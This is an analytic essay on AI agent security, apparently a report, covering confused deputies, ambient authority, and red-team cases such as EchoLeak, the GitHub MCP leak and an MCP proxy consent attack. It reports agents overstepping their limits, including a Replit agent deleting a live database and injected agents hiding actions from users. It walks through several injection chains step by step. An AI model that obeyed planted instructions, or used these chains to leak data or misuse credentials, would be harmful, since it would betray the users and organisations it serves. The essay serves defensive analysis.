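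The record gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow agents, calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability uncovered to date. However, an assessment in the record by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists no exploitation as of 14 January 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) also reported no evidence of attacks. On 30 October 2025, a week after AppOmni's report, ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts. It replaced the credentials and removed the example agent.

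The case counts as agent identity abuse because someone acted through an agent under a false identity. However, that identity was a person's, and the agent could not detect that its administrator was a stranger. The underlying problem was an authentication flaw, which had greater consequences because it gave access to an agent.

### Moltbook: real tokens and doubtful agents

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, went viral in late January 2026. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz describes how its researchers found within minutes of browsing the site that anyone could read and change the entire database. The site ran on Supabase, the database service in General Analysis's demonstration. Supabase lets a website publish a key in its pages, which is safe as long as the database has rules about who may see which rows. Moltbook had no such rules, so the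 public key gave access to the whole database.

The exposed data included 1.5 million agent tokens. An attacker could have used these to post and send messages as any agent on the site, including the most popular ones. The database also held 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents, some of which contained keys for OpenAI's services. Wiz contacted the site's maintainer at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the last fix was in place by 01:00 the next day. Wiz proved that impersonation was possible but did not report that anyone had used the tokens to do it.

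The exposure of Moltbook's accounts was an ordinary access-control failure. Wiz traced it to a single configuration setting, and the same mistake would have exposed the accounts of human members. The risk was greater with agents because they read posts on the site as input. Wiz confirmed that it could edit existing posts even after a first fix had blocked access to sensitive tables. An attacker could have used that access to place instructions in front of thousands of agents.

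Wiz also found that the site had no way to verify whether an agent was "actually AI or just a human with a script", in the words of Wiz's Gal Nagli, quoted in Fortune (2026). For Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook*, a researcher joined the network posing as an AI agent. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of some 88 each. Nagli concluded that the network was largely humans operating fleets of bots. The ratio is good evidence of mass registration but weaker evidence of who wrote the posts, since one person can own 88 agents that each write their own posts.

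Better protection for the tokens would not have stopped people from posing as agents, because a token only identifies an account, and an owner who types a post by hand has the right token. Websites have long tried to keep out programs that pose as people, but this problem is harder because a person can always have a program submit what the person wrote.

Whether an owner commits identity abuse by posting as their agent depends on what "identity" includes. The owner has authority over the account, so posting from it doesn't abuse permissions. If identity includes persona, the owner is using a false one, but a rule that broad would also cover an owner who only corrects the agent's spelling. A more useful test is whether someone relied on the claim to be an agent. A joke that a person posts under an agent's name does little harm. It would be different if a researcher used the posts as evidence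 of how agents behave, or if another service gave the account access because it supposedly belonged to an agent.

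## The confused deputy

The accounts assistant was a confused deputy when it gave Dana a colleague's salary. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short paper describing an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true", with inessential details changed.

### The compiler and the billing file

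Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on which language features people used, in a file in its own directory, SYSX. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a permission called a home files license, which let it write to any file in SYSX, including the company's billing records.

A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open that file for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a license for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records. Hardy does not say whether the customer meant any harm, but the result would have been the same either way.

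None of the obvious fixes works. The compiler could refuse file names outside the customer's directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever Tymshare added another. According to Hardy, the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare granted the license. To notice this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

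The accounts assistant could have gone wrong in the same way. The database query tool was safe for Dana to use while the assistant's service account could read only invoices. When the company expanded the account's access to serve the payroll manager, Dana could also reach payroll data through the tool, although nobody had changed the tool's code.

### Ambient authority

The compiler got authority from the customer who ran it and from the license Tymshare gave it. It needed the license to write statistics and the customer's authority to write debugging output. Its request contained only a file name, so it could not specify which authority to use, and the operating system allowed the write if either one permitted it.

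Ambient authority is permission that applies without the program specifying on whose behalf it is acting. Lecture slides from Purdue University describe it as authority that is "automatically exercised, but not selected" and identify it as the cause of the confused deputy problem. The assistant's credential is ambient because the software attaches it to every query, whether the query is for Dana, for the payroll manager or for a nightly job with no user.

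To fix this, Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use. If the compiler had asked to open the billing file on the customer's authority, the operating system would have refused. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and not all of these concerned files. The rules for opening a file were already growing, and they contained 14 "ands" and "ors" when Hardy last wrote them down.

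Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and authorizes its use. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would hand it another for the debugging file. A customer with no capability for the billing file would have nothing to hand over, even if they knew the file's name. Hardy worked for Key Logic, which built an operating system on this principle, so he had a commercial interest in the conclusion. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) also favors capabilities, and rejects the common view that they are formally equivalent to access control lists, the more familiar lists of who may use what.

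Surapani and colleagues argue that a confused deputy cannot arise in a system built strictly on capabilities, although they found no agent framework that enforces this principle from end to end. Their argument is sound for authority the agent does not hold during the task. If the assistant held references only to the invoice tables while working for Dana, it could not reach payroll however she worded her request. The argument is weaker when an agent holds several references at once. The compiler's programmers could specify in code which capability to use for each output, but an agent's model makes that choice as it works and may choose wrongly.

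### The condition in formal terms

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* gives an exact condition. Let *R* be the set of permitted pairs, so that (Dana, invoices) is in *R* if Dana may access invoices. An agent acts as a confused deputy when an authenticated user's request leads it to access a resource and both of these hold:

- (user, resource) ∉ *R*: the user may not access the resource.
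- (agent, resource) ∈ *R*: the agent may access it.

Dana's request meets the condition because (Dana, payroll) is not in *R*, (assistant, payroll) is, and the assistant ran the query. The framework gives an almost identical example, in which an employee without access to the human-resources database asks an agent to show everyone's salary. Hardy's accident also meets the condition, with the customer as the user, the compiler as the agent and the billing file as the resource.

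The framework describes this failure as a violation of source authorization, its requirement that an agent act only on instructions from authorized sources. But the formal test for that property checks only whether the source is authenticated. Dana is authenticated, so her request passes. A check for data isolation, a separate property, could catch the query if the software traced its contents to Dana, because she may not send anything to the payroll table. If the software treated the query as the assistant's own text, the query would pass that check too. A company therefore needs to test the two-part condition directly, not just check that instructions come from a logged-in employee.

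It also matters where the company keeps *R*. The framework describes an attack in which a malicious document writes a false note to an agent's memory, saying that a user, Alice, has temporary administrator rights to all databases. When Alice later asks for data, the agent acts as if she had those rights. Her real permissions have not changed, but the model relies on its own record of them. If the assistant's software asks the model whether Dana may see payroll, anyone who can write to the model's memory can influence the answer.

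### Shared permissions

A natural repair is to let the agent perform an act only if the user and the agent may both perform it. In set notation, the agent's permissions while it works for Dana are

*P*(Dana) ∩ *P*(assistant),

where ∩ means "the members that both sets have in common". The payroll table is in the assistant's set but not in Dana's, so the software refuses her request. When the payroll manager asks the same question, the table is in both sets and the query runs. The software needs to know who is asking, which a shared service account does not reveal by itself.

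Suppose Dana may also start payments to suppliers. The table applies the rule to four acts by the assistant during her session.

| Act | May Dana do it? | May the assistant do it? | Result | Is the result right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a colleague's salary | No | Yes | Blocked | Yes |
| Pay the supplier that Dana named | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Yes |
| Pay a fraudster whose email the model mistook for an instruction | Yes | Yes | Allowed | No |
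| Record Dana's query in an audit log that staff may not edit | No | Yes | Blocked | No |

The payment to the fraudster goes through because the rule compares Dana's permissions with the assistant's but doesn't check what the payment is for. Both are allowed to start payments, and neither set of permissions distinguishes a genuine supplier from a false one.

The rule can also be too strict, as in the case of the audit log. Tymshare's compiler likewise had to write to a statistics file that its customers were not supposed to touch. Hardy warns anyone trying to solve the problem without capabilities to remember that file. An agent sometimes needs authority that its user lacks, so the software has to separate what the agent does for the user from what it does for the company.

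### The invoice path

The fraudster's email becomes more dangerous when one agent can pass work to another. Surapani and colleagues trace such a case in six steps, here with Dana as the user:

1. Dana asks an orchestrator, or orchestration agent, to summarize the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains text from an outsider.
3. The text asks for an action, such as forwarding data or starting a payment.
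4. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent without passing on the limit that the task was read-only.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The payment service authenticates the caller but cannot tell that an outsider's text led the orchestrator beyond what Dana had delegated.

The fraudster's words can do little before step 4, because the task until then is only to read and summarize. At step 4, they can lead to a payment, because the finance agent has the authority to pay and no record that the task excluded payments. The shared-permissions rule does not stop the payment if Dana may start payments herself. To stop it, the software would have to allow only actions that meet three conditions: Dana may do them, the finance agent may do them, and the task covers them. This task covers only reading, so the payment would fail. But Dana gave her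 instruction in a sentence, so somebody would first have to write down what the task covers in a form that software can check.

Surapani and colleagues identify three differences between a confused deputy of this kind and one in an operating system. One is that the agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt. Tymshare's compiler would have overwritten the billing file every time it was given the file's name, and a programmer who looked in the right place could have predicted this. An orchestrator might ignore the fraudster's message once, then pass it on after a small change of wording. A successful test therefore gives less assurance about the next run.

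Authority is also spread across more parties. Hardy's compiler combined two sources of authority on one machine, and the operating system that granted access had information about both. In the invoice path, authority passes from Dana and her employer through two agents to a payment service, which may belong to another company and receives only the last agent's request.

The remaining difference is that the harmful request can arrive as content in a document, email or tool result, rather than as an explicit call. The fraudster's request arrived this way, but Dana asked for the salary openly, in the chat window meant for requests. The older case was partly similar, since the customer's file name was also text that the compiler passed on. The larger change is in who can supply the text. A person had to run the compiler to misuse it, whereas anyone who knows the address of the supplier mailbox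 can send text that reaches the orchestrator.

### The flaw in MCP proxies

A deputy can also be confused without any mistake by a language model. Security guidance from Model Context Protocol describes such a flaw in MCP proxies, which are tool servers that connect agents to another company's service. Suppose the accounts assistant reaches an online document store through a proxy. Many client programs use the proxy, but the document store knows it as a single client with one fixed identifier. An attack is possible when four conditions hold together:

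- The proxy uses the same fixed identifier with the document store for all its clients.
- New client programs can register themselves with the proxy.
- After a user first approves the proxy, the document store leaves a cookie in the user's browser as a record of that consent.
- The proxy does not ask the user to approve each new client.

Dana has already approved the connection for the accounts assistant. An attacker registers a different client program with the proxy, gives an address they control, and sends Dana a link that requests access for the new client. When she clicks it, her browser sends the old cookie and the document store skips the approval page. The proxy then sends an authorization code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can use the document store as Dana.

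The proxy is the confused deputy here because it used Dana's consent to one client for another. The cookie records that she approved the proxy but not which client she approved it for, much as the compiler's request contained a file name but not whose authority it was using. The outsider gains Dana's own authority without an account with her employer. The framework's condition starts from a request by an authenticated user, so it describes Dana's payroll query better than this attack.

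The fix is to tie each consent to one client. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires proxies with fixed identifiers to get the user's consent for each client that registers itself. The consent page must name the client, list the permissions it requests and show the address that will receive the tokens. The July 2026 version of the protocol deprecated this kind of self-registration, but proxies that still support it remain open to the attack.

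The guidance also warns against a similar mistake with state handles, though it does not use the term "confused deputy" for this case. MCP has no sessions, so a server that needs to remember a shopping cart, for example, between requests issues an identifier, or handle, that the client sends back each time. The server has authority over every cart, so if it does not check who owns a handle, anyone who obtains or guesses the handle can use that authority to change another user's cart. A handle identifies an object but, unlike one of Hardy's capabilities, does not authorize its use, and the guidance forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication.

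### Permission for a tool and permission for a call

Developers usually build agents with frameworks, which supply the loop and the code that runs tools. If these frameworks checked every call against the company's rules, they would stop many confused deputies from doing harm. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined whether they do. A "capability gate" controls which tools an agent can use at all, and has little to do with Hardy's capabilities. Per-call authorization decides whether a particular call, with its specific values, may go ahead. A gate can give the accounts assistant a payment tool but cannot determine whether account 4471 should receive the money.

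Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, audited the public source code of three systems: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which lets agents use Stripe's payment services. The aim was to find out whether any fixed rule checks the values in a model's tool call before the tool runs and refuses the call if the check fails. All three systems limit which tools or operations are available, but none checks the values against an authorization policy by default.

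LangChain finds the tool by name, validates the form of the input in common cases and runs the tool. Its callbacks can observe a call, but returning a refusal from a callback does not reliably stop the call. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and passes the model's values to it. Stripe's toolkit adds an allowlist of actions and can use a key with restricted permissions, but within those limits it forwards the amount, currency and customer that the model supplies. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote servers, which may have further checks. Developers can add their own controls to any of these systems. Mellafe Zuvic presents the findings as a gap in the defaults rather than as software vulnerabilities.

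To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic wrote a LangChain tool that changes the account that receives a merchant's money, and connected it to a mock payment system. LangChain ran a fixed call, standing in for the output of a manipulated model, that replaced the merchant's account with an attacker's. ScopeGate, a control that Mellafe Zuvic built for the study, refused the same call because the new account was not on a list of verified accounts.

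ScopeGate uses no language model. It checks in turn that the policy covers the tool, that restricted values are on their allowlists, that any amount of money is a valid number below a ceiling, and, where the policy requires it, that calls with lasting effects carry a key to prevent repetition. It refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error. The policy must come from the operator and contain nothing a model wrote, because a manipulated model could add the attacker's account to an allowlist.

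In the main tests, ScopeGate blocked every unauthorized call:

| Test | Unauthorized calls | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared attempts to get around the checks | 48 | 0 |
| A model that received the reasons for each refusal and tried again, over 40 rounds | 29 | 0 |
| A payment agent running Latam-GPT, a Latin American model | 10 | 0 |

It also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a control test. The 48 prepared attempts had exposed a mistake in an earlier prototype, which accepted the special value "not a number" as an amount below the ceiling. That is a good reason to publish such tests, but it also shows how much the result depends on the cases the tester thought of. The ten legitimate calls are weak evidence about ordinary business use. Even if they were a random sample, a control that wrongly refused 26% of legitimate calls would still have about a 5% chance of allowing all ten, since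 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. Mellafe Zuvic both designed the control and wrote the tests, so independent testing would be valuable.

A companion benchmark estimated how often models would make such calls. The injected text presented a harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models, of the kind companies might use for high-volume work, attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. The source gives no confidence interval for the difference, and some flagships also had high rates. The figures measure attempts in a sandbox rather than successful attacks, and they come from one author's scenarios and one way of delivering the text. They do suggest that a company that moves its agent to a cheaper model should not assume the new model will refuse as often as the old one.

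ScopeGate has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses to the shared-permissions rule. It would block the payment to the fraudster because the fraudster's account is not on the supplier list. But its published decision procedure does not check the call against the requester's permissions. If the policy lets the assistant query payroll for the payroll manager, ScopeGate would allow the same query for Dana unless the company loaded a separate policy for each user. Neither control would stop the assistant from paying the wrong approved supplier.

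### Identity abuse or tool misuse?

Specialists have not settled how to classify the confused deputy. In *Update ASI02_Tool_Misuse_and_Exploitation .md*, Gaurav M and Riggs Goodman submitted an early draft of OWASP's entry on tool misuse for review. Its examples included a "cross-agent confused deputy", in which one agent convinces another to carry out privileged tasks. A reviewer objected that this looked more like an identity problem, which would put it under ASI03.

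One contributor to the discussion proposed a rule for classifying cases that involve two agents, A and B. If A acted as a different principal, for example with a fake token or a forged signature, the case is identity abuse. If A only persuaded B to do something B already had permission to do, it is tool misuse. If A did both, and the false identity made the misuse possible, identity is the primary cause. The discussion concerned a draft, so it shows how some contributors reasoned rather than what OWASP decided.

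Sotiropoulos's slides on the Top 10 conflict with the draft's rule less than they appear to. They illustrate identity abuse with a confused deputy, the orchestration agent that used a coding assistant's leaked GitHub token. The agent acted as a different principal when it used that token, so the case is identity abuse under the draft's rule too.

Other publications separate the confused deputy from tool misuse but do not classify it as a form of identity abuse. Zhang and colleagues list confused deputy attacks and tool abuse as separate threats that arise once agents can act on the world. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* explains the distinction. In what it calls capability misuse, the agent takes an action that it has permission to take but that does not serve the task. Its example is a cooking assistant that looks through a user's medical records when the user asked only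 for recipe suggestions. A confused deputy may do exactly what the user asked, but with permissions the user does not have.

Dana's payroll request shows how these approaches differ more clearly than the GitHub example does, because she used her own login and the assistant used its own credential.

| Approach | Question | Answer for Dana's request | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft discussion (M and Goodman) | Did the requester pass as another principal? | No, she asked as herself | Tool misuse |
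| Sotiropoulos's slides | Did the agent have more authority than it should have had? | Yes, for a request from Dana | Identity abuse |
| Zhang and colleagues | Which threat in the list fits? | A confused deputy attack | Separate from tool abuse |
| *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* | Did the agent use a permission that the user lacked? | Yes | Confused deputy, not capability misuse |

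The draft's rule is practical because an investigator can often establish from logs whether someone used a false identity. But it misclassifies Dana's request as tool misuse. The company would then look for a fault in how the assistant chose or used its tool and find none, because the query was correct and was what she asked for. The fault is that the assistant's authority over payroll should not have applied to a request from Dana. That is identity abuse, even though nobody pretended to be anyone else.

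A better question is whether the principal the agent was working for could have authorized the act. Dana could not authorize a payroll query, so the assistant's query was identity abuse. She could authorize payments to suppliers, so when her assistant pays a fraudster because of an email, the payment is tool misuse. The fraudster's lack of authority doesn't make the payment identity abuse, because the assistant was working for Dana.

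The invoice path is harder to classify because Dana could have authorized a payment but had asked only for a summary. If the company had recorded the read-only limit in the orchestrator's credential and the hand-off dropped it, the finance agent acted under authority that nobody had granted for that task. This is identity abuse that made tool misuse possible. If the limit existed only in the wording of Dana's request, each agent stayed within its credentials, and the payment is tool misuse.

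## How the two threats differ from prompt injection

In the invoice path, the fraudster's words change what the orchestrator tries to do, and the finance agent carries it out using a payment tool and a valid credential. Prompt injection is a way to influence a model, while tool misuse and identity abuse are things an agent does with its authority, whatever influenced it. Injection often causes these two threats, but it can occur without them, and they can have other causes.

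*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* defines indirect prompt injection as a case where an agent follows an instruction in material it reads, the instruction's source has no authority to give it, and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The framework rejects a simpler definition that counts any instruction inside data as an attack, because a document that tells the agent to delete a file may be a clean-up list that the user wrote. In direct prompt injection, the text comes from an authorized user and conflicts with instructions that have higher authority, such as the developer's.

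Neither definition requires the agent to call a tool. In the framework, an action can be a message to the user, so a false sentence in a summary is enough to meet either definition.

### Four combinations

| | Harmful use of authority | No harmful use of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | A fraudster's email leads the accounts assistant to pay a false supplier | Hidden text in a job application leads a model to give the applicant a high score |
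| No injection | The assistant confuses two suppliers and pays the wrong one, or gives Dana a colleague's salary | The assistant pays the right invoice |

The job application example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A recruiter's system uses a model to check whether a CV meets the requirements, and the applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. If the model only returns a score to a recruiter, the injection has worked but no tool has acted. A better candidate may be harmed by losing an interview, but no credential was involved. If the company lets the system send interview invitations, the same hidden line causes a harmful tool call, and the case moves one cell to the left.

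In the lower left cell, nobody has planted any text. Dana asked for the salary openly, and the assistant did what she asked. The deletion of the live database at Replit belongs there too, since Sotiropoulos attributes it to a maintenance task the agent made up.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In June 2025, Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw that let an outsider extract that material by sending one email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack chain. "Zero-click" means the employee did not have to click on anything.

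| Step | What acted | Whose permission applied |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions that Copilot will read | The mail system | The outsider's, since anyone may write to the employee |
| The employee asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material | Copilot's search tool | The employee's |
| The model follows the email and puts confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer | The model, without a tool call | The employee's, under which Copilot had read the data |
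| The employee's screen loads the image, which sends the data to the attacker's server | The chat interface, through a Microsoft service | The interface's, which allowed it to load images through that service |

The permission behind the injected text changed, although the text itself stayed the same. The attacker had no account with the company and could not query Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Copilot could read the emails and files that the employee could read. This put anything Copilot had collected for its answer at risk, including earlier messages in the chat.

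EchoLeak was a harmful use of the employee's authority, but it fits the definition of tool misuse only loosely. Copilot used the search tool as intended, to retrieve material for the employee's question. It could not send email on its own, so the data left when the chat interface loaded an image. The agent does not call that function, so a check on each tool call would not have stopped the data at that point. Sotiropoulos describes a variant in which the agent replies to the attacker with the whole conversation and its attachments. That variant is plainly tool misuse because the email tool sends the data.

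Whether EchoLeak was also identity abuse depends on whether one treats the request as the attacker's or the employee's. Ravia compares the email to a program with few rights that uses a more privileged program to reach files. From the attacker's side, Copilot was a confused deputy. But Copilot was working for the employee, and the test used for Dana's requests is whether the person the agent is working for could have authorized the act. EchoLeak was not identity abuse by that test, because the employee had access to everything Copilot read. It would have been if Copilot had used a shared service account to retrieve files that the employee could not open.

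Sotiropoulos and colleagues list EchoLeak under a different OWASP entry, Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), which covers attacks that change what an agent is trying to achieve. This label describes the cause well but does not show whose access the attacker exploited.

Aim Labs reported the flaw privately in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone weaponized prompt injection to extract data from a production system. That claim is too strong, because EchoLeak was a proof of concept and the technique was not new. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) calls it an extended variant of attacks seen "in a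 dozen different products already". Ravia claims only that this was the first such attack on a widely used AI product to need no particular action by the user, which is easier to defend.

### The GitHub demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) demonstrated an attack chain in which all the damage came from the agent's use of its own tools. A user had connected Claude Desktop, an application that can run agents, to GitHub through GitHub's official MCP server. The user owned a public code repository and several private ones, which the researchers had created for the demonstration.

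| Step | Tool that acted | Whose permission applied |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker files an issue, a public bug report, containing instructions for an agent | None of the agent's tools | The public's, since anyone may file an issue in a public repository |
| The user asks the agent to look at the open issues | The tool that reads issues | The user's |
| The agent follows the attacker's text and reads the private repositories | The tools that read repositories | The user's |
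| The agent puts what it found into a pull request, a proposed change to the code, in the public repository | The tool that creates pull requests | The user's |

The pull request exposed the names of private projects, along with the user's salary and plan to move to South America. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the agent could reach this information because the MCP server works on the user's account. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

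This was tool misuse through a harmful sequence of actions. A developer may well want an agent to read issues, read private code and propose changes. The harm came from moving private information to a public place, as in General Analysis's demonstration with Supabase.

The GitHub attack was not identity abuse by the test applied to EchoLeak, because the user could have read the private repositories and published their contents. The agent did open the pull request under the user's account without being asked to by the user, which resembles OWASP's scenario of an agent that sends malicious email as a user. But in that scenario the user's name helps cause the harm, because recipients trust a message from a colleague. The GitHub attacker did not need anyone to trust the pull request, since the same text would have revealed the salary if posted from any account.

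Invariant Labs says the problem affects any agent that uses GitHub's server, whatever the model. The demonstration used one model, Claude 4 Opus, and one application. It shows that the chain can work, but not how often or whether every model would follow the text. Invariant Labs sells tools for detecting such chains.

The launch announcement of OWASP's Top 10 lists a "GitHub MCP exploit" as an example of supply-chain vulnerabilities (ASI04). If Sotiropoulos and colleagues mean Invariant Labs' demonstration, the label fits poorly. Invariant Labs found no flaw in the GitHub MCP server's code, and the attack used trusted, unaltered tools, with the attacker controlling only the text of a GitHub issue.

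In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison attributes the leak to what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Only exposure to malicious instructions concerns prompt injection. The other two depend on the agent's permissions, and removing either would have prevented the leak even if the model had followed every instruction in the issue.

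### Why prompt injection is not like SQL injection

The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's filter for catching injected instructions before they reached Copilot. The email read like ordinary instructions to the employee who received it, which Ravia says makes such an email inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect. A filter examines only the text, but whether a sentence is an instruction to the model depends on who is reading it.

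Programmers have met a similar problem with SQL, the language in which many programs query databases. If a website builds a query by inserting the text a visitor types into a search box, the visitor can type something that the database reads as part of the command, and may extract or change the whole database. This attack is called SQL injection, and parameterized queries reliably prevent it. The developer sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

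David C argued in December 2025 that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. A database handles commands and data differently, so a developer can enforce the separation. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. When the accounts assistant opens an email, Dana's request and the supplier's words are both part of that text. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, mark which passages are data, or try to detect attacks. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction that the technology itself lacks.

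David C therefore prefers to describe a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, as Tymshare did when it let its compiler choose between two authorities. With a model, they can only make confusion less likely and limit the damage. He recommends that designers assess the worst case by assuming the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. The accounts assistant's designers would ask what a fraudster could do with the payment tool, rather than how convincing a fraudster's email might be.

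His argument accurately describes how models process text, but the forecast is less certain, and he words it as a possibility. It also applies to the model and not necessarily to the whole system, because ordinary software can restrict what the model reads or which calls it may make afterwards. Even without a strict boundary, not every attack succeeds, and models differ greatly in how often they follow injected text.

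### How often injection leads to harmful actions

Researchers usually test for prompt injection by giving an agent an ordinary task, planting an instruction in something it will read, and checking whether it follows that instruction. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, established this method for agents with tools for email, banking and similar work. Early tests used a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can reword an attack and try again. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that models are still vulnerable to attacks that adapt to them.

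*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack agents built on 13 models, across 41 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent email. Text planted in a marketing message tells the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Marking an email as read is a nearly harmless tool call, yet the user would miss the deadline.

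In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3.2% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A rate per attempt understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

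1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 39% chance of at least one success. At 8.5% per attempt, ten attempts have a 59% chance. These figures only show the scale of the effect, because they assume that attempts are independent, while real attackers learn and some scenarios are easier than others. In the competition, successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts instead of levelling off, which offers some support for the calculation.

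The competition's conditions favored the attackers, who could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. The results are incomplete even as a bound, because the rules excluded most successful attacks that left a visible trace and the organizers judged only the attempts that participants chose to submit. The organizers also switched off extended reasoning in most of the models, so those models might behave differently in ordinary use.

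*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents that type commands into a computer, with only one run for each combination of model, task and attack. The 40 tasks included fixing software and managing files, and the planted instructions told the agents to leak keys, create administrator accounts or cause other damage. Across 26,220 runs without added defenses, a language model judged the attack successful in 19.6% of runs on average, with a range from 3.2% to 41.9% between models. Checks for traces of the attack, such as a changed file or a request to the attacker's server, gave an average of 15.4%.

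The gap between these averages may partly reflect the difference between injection and harmful action. The judge counted a run as compromised if the planted text influenced the agent's actions or decisions, while the automatic checks looked for evidence of the attack's effects. Either method can make mistakes, so some of the gap may come from errors rather than injection without harm. For harmful tool calls, 15.4% is the more relevant figure. Both averages include old and small models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, so neither gives the rate for a current leading model.

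Automated attackers can also revise their text after each failure. *IterInject* (2026) tested this on four open-weight models, with 248 simulated cases for each. The attacks eventually succeeded in 35% of cases against GLM-5.1, after an average of 6.2 tries, and in 96% against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, after an average of 1.6. Attacks that stole data needed fewer tries than those that made the agent do direct harm.

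| Test | Attempts allowed | What the rate counts | Range between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Repeated attempts by people | Successful attempts | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | One run per combination | Successful runs, according to the judge | 3.2% to 41.9% |
| *IterInject* | Repeated automated revisions | Cases in which any attempt succeeded | 35% to 96% |

These ranges can't be used to compare models across tests. The 96% is high partly because a case counts as a success if any attempt works, while the 0.5% is low partly because every failed attempt lowers the rate. The tests also differ in their models, tasks and attacks. A company choosing a model would need a test with its own tools, and would have to decide how many attempts an outsider could realistically make. An outsider could make many attempts on the accounts assistant, because it reads a mailbox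 that anyone can write to.

All three tests also start after an attacker has planted something. They measure how often an agent then moves into the upper left cell of the table, but not how often it pays the wrong supplier when nothing has been planted.

### Is the new category only a new name?

A skeptic could accept all of this and still object that tool misuse and identity abuse are unnecessary categories. The argument has three premises:

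1. Whenever an agent misuses a tool or an identity, the model has followed text that it should have ignored.
2. If every case has this one cause, removing the cause prevents every case.
3. A separate name for the effects is useful only if it points to a different cause or a different remedy.

It follows that the new categories merely rename the consequences of prompt injection, and that companies should concentrate on preventing injection.

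The two documented chains support this view, since both began with planted text. Ravia considers indirect prompt injection the best existing classification for EchoLeak, and Microsoft described the flaw as "AI command injection". OWASP's older definition of tool misuse (T2), which requires an attacker, is also close to the skeptic's view.

The first premise is false, because the lower left cell of the table is not empty. When the assistant confuses two suppliers with similar names, every document is genuine and nobody has tried to influence the model, so even a perfect defense against injection would not change the payment. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, classifies the failure to separate instructions from data as the main mechanism of injection, but only as an amplifying factor in tool call failures, which have a different main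 mechanism. This classification is a judgment and not an experimental result, but the case of the two suppliers doesn't depend on it.

The fault in Dana's payroll example is that the service account can read payroll on her behalf, and the remedy is to apply her own permissions to the query. The company's standing instructions did not tell the assistant to withhold salaries from clerks. If they had, the skeptic could call Dana's request a direct prompt injection, because it would conflict with an instruction of higher standing. But the service account could still read payroll for her, and the only obstacle would be an instruction that the model might not follow.

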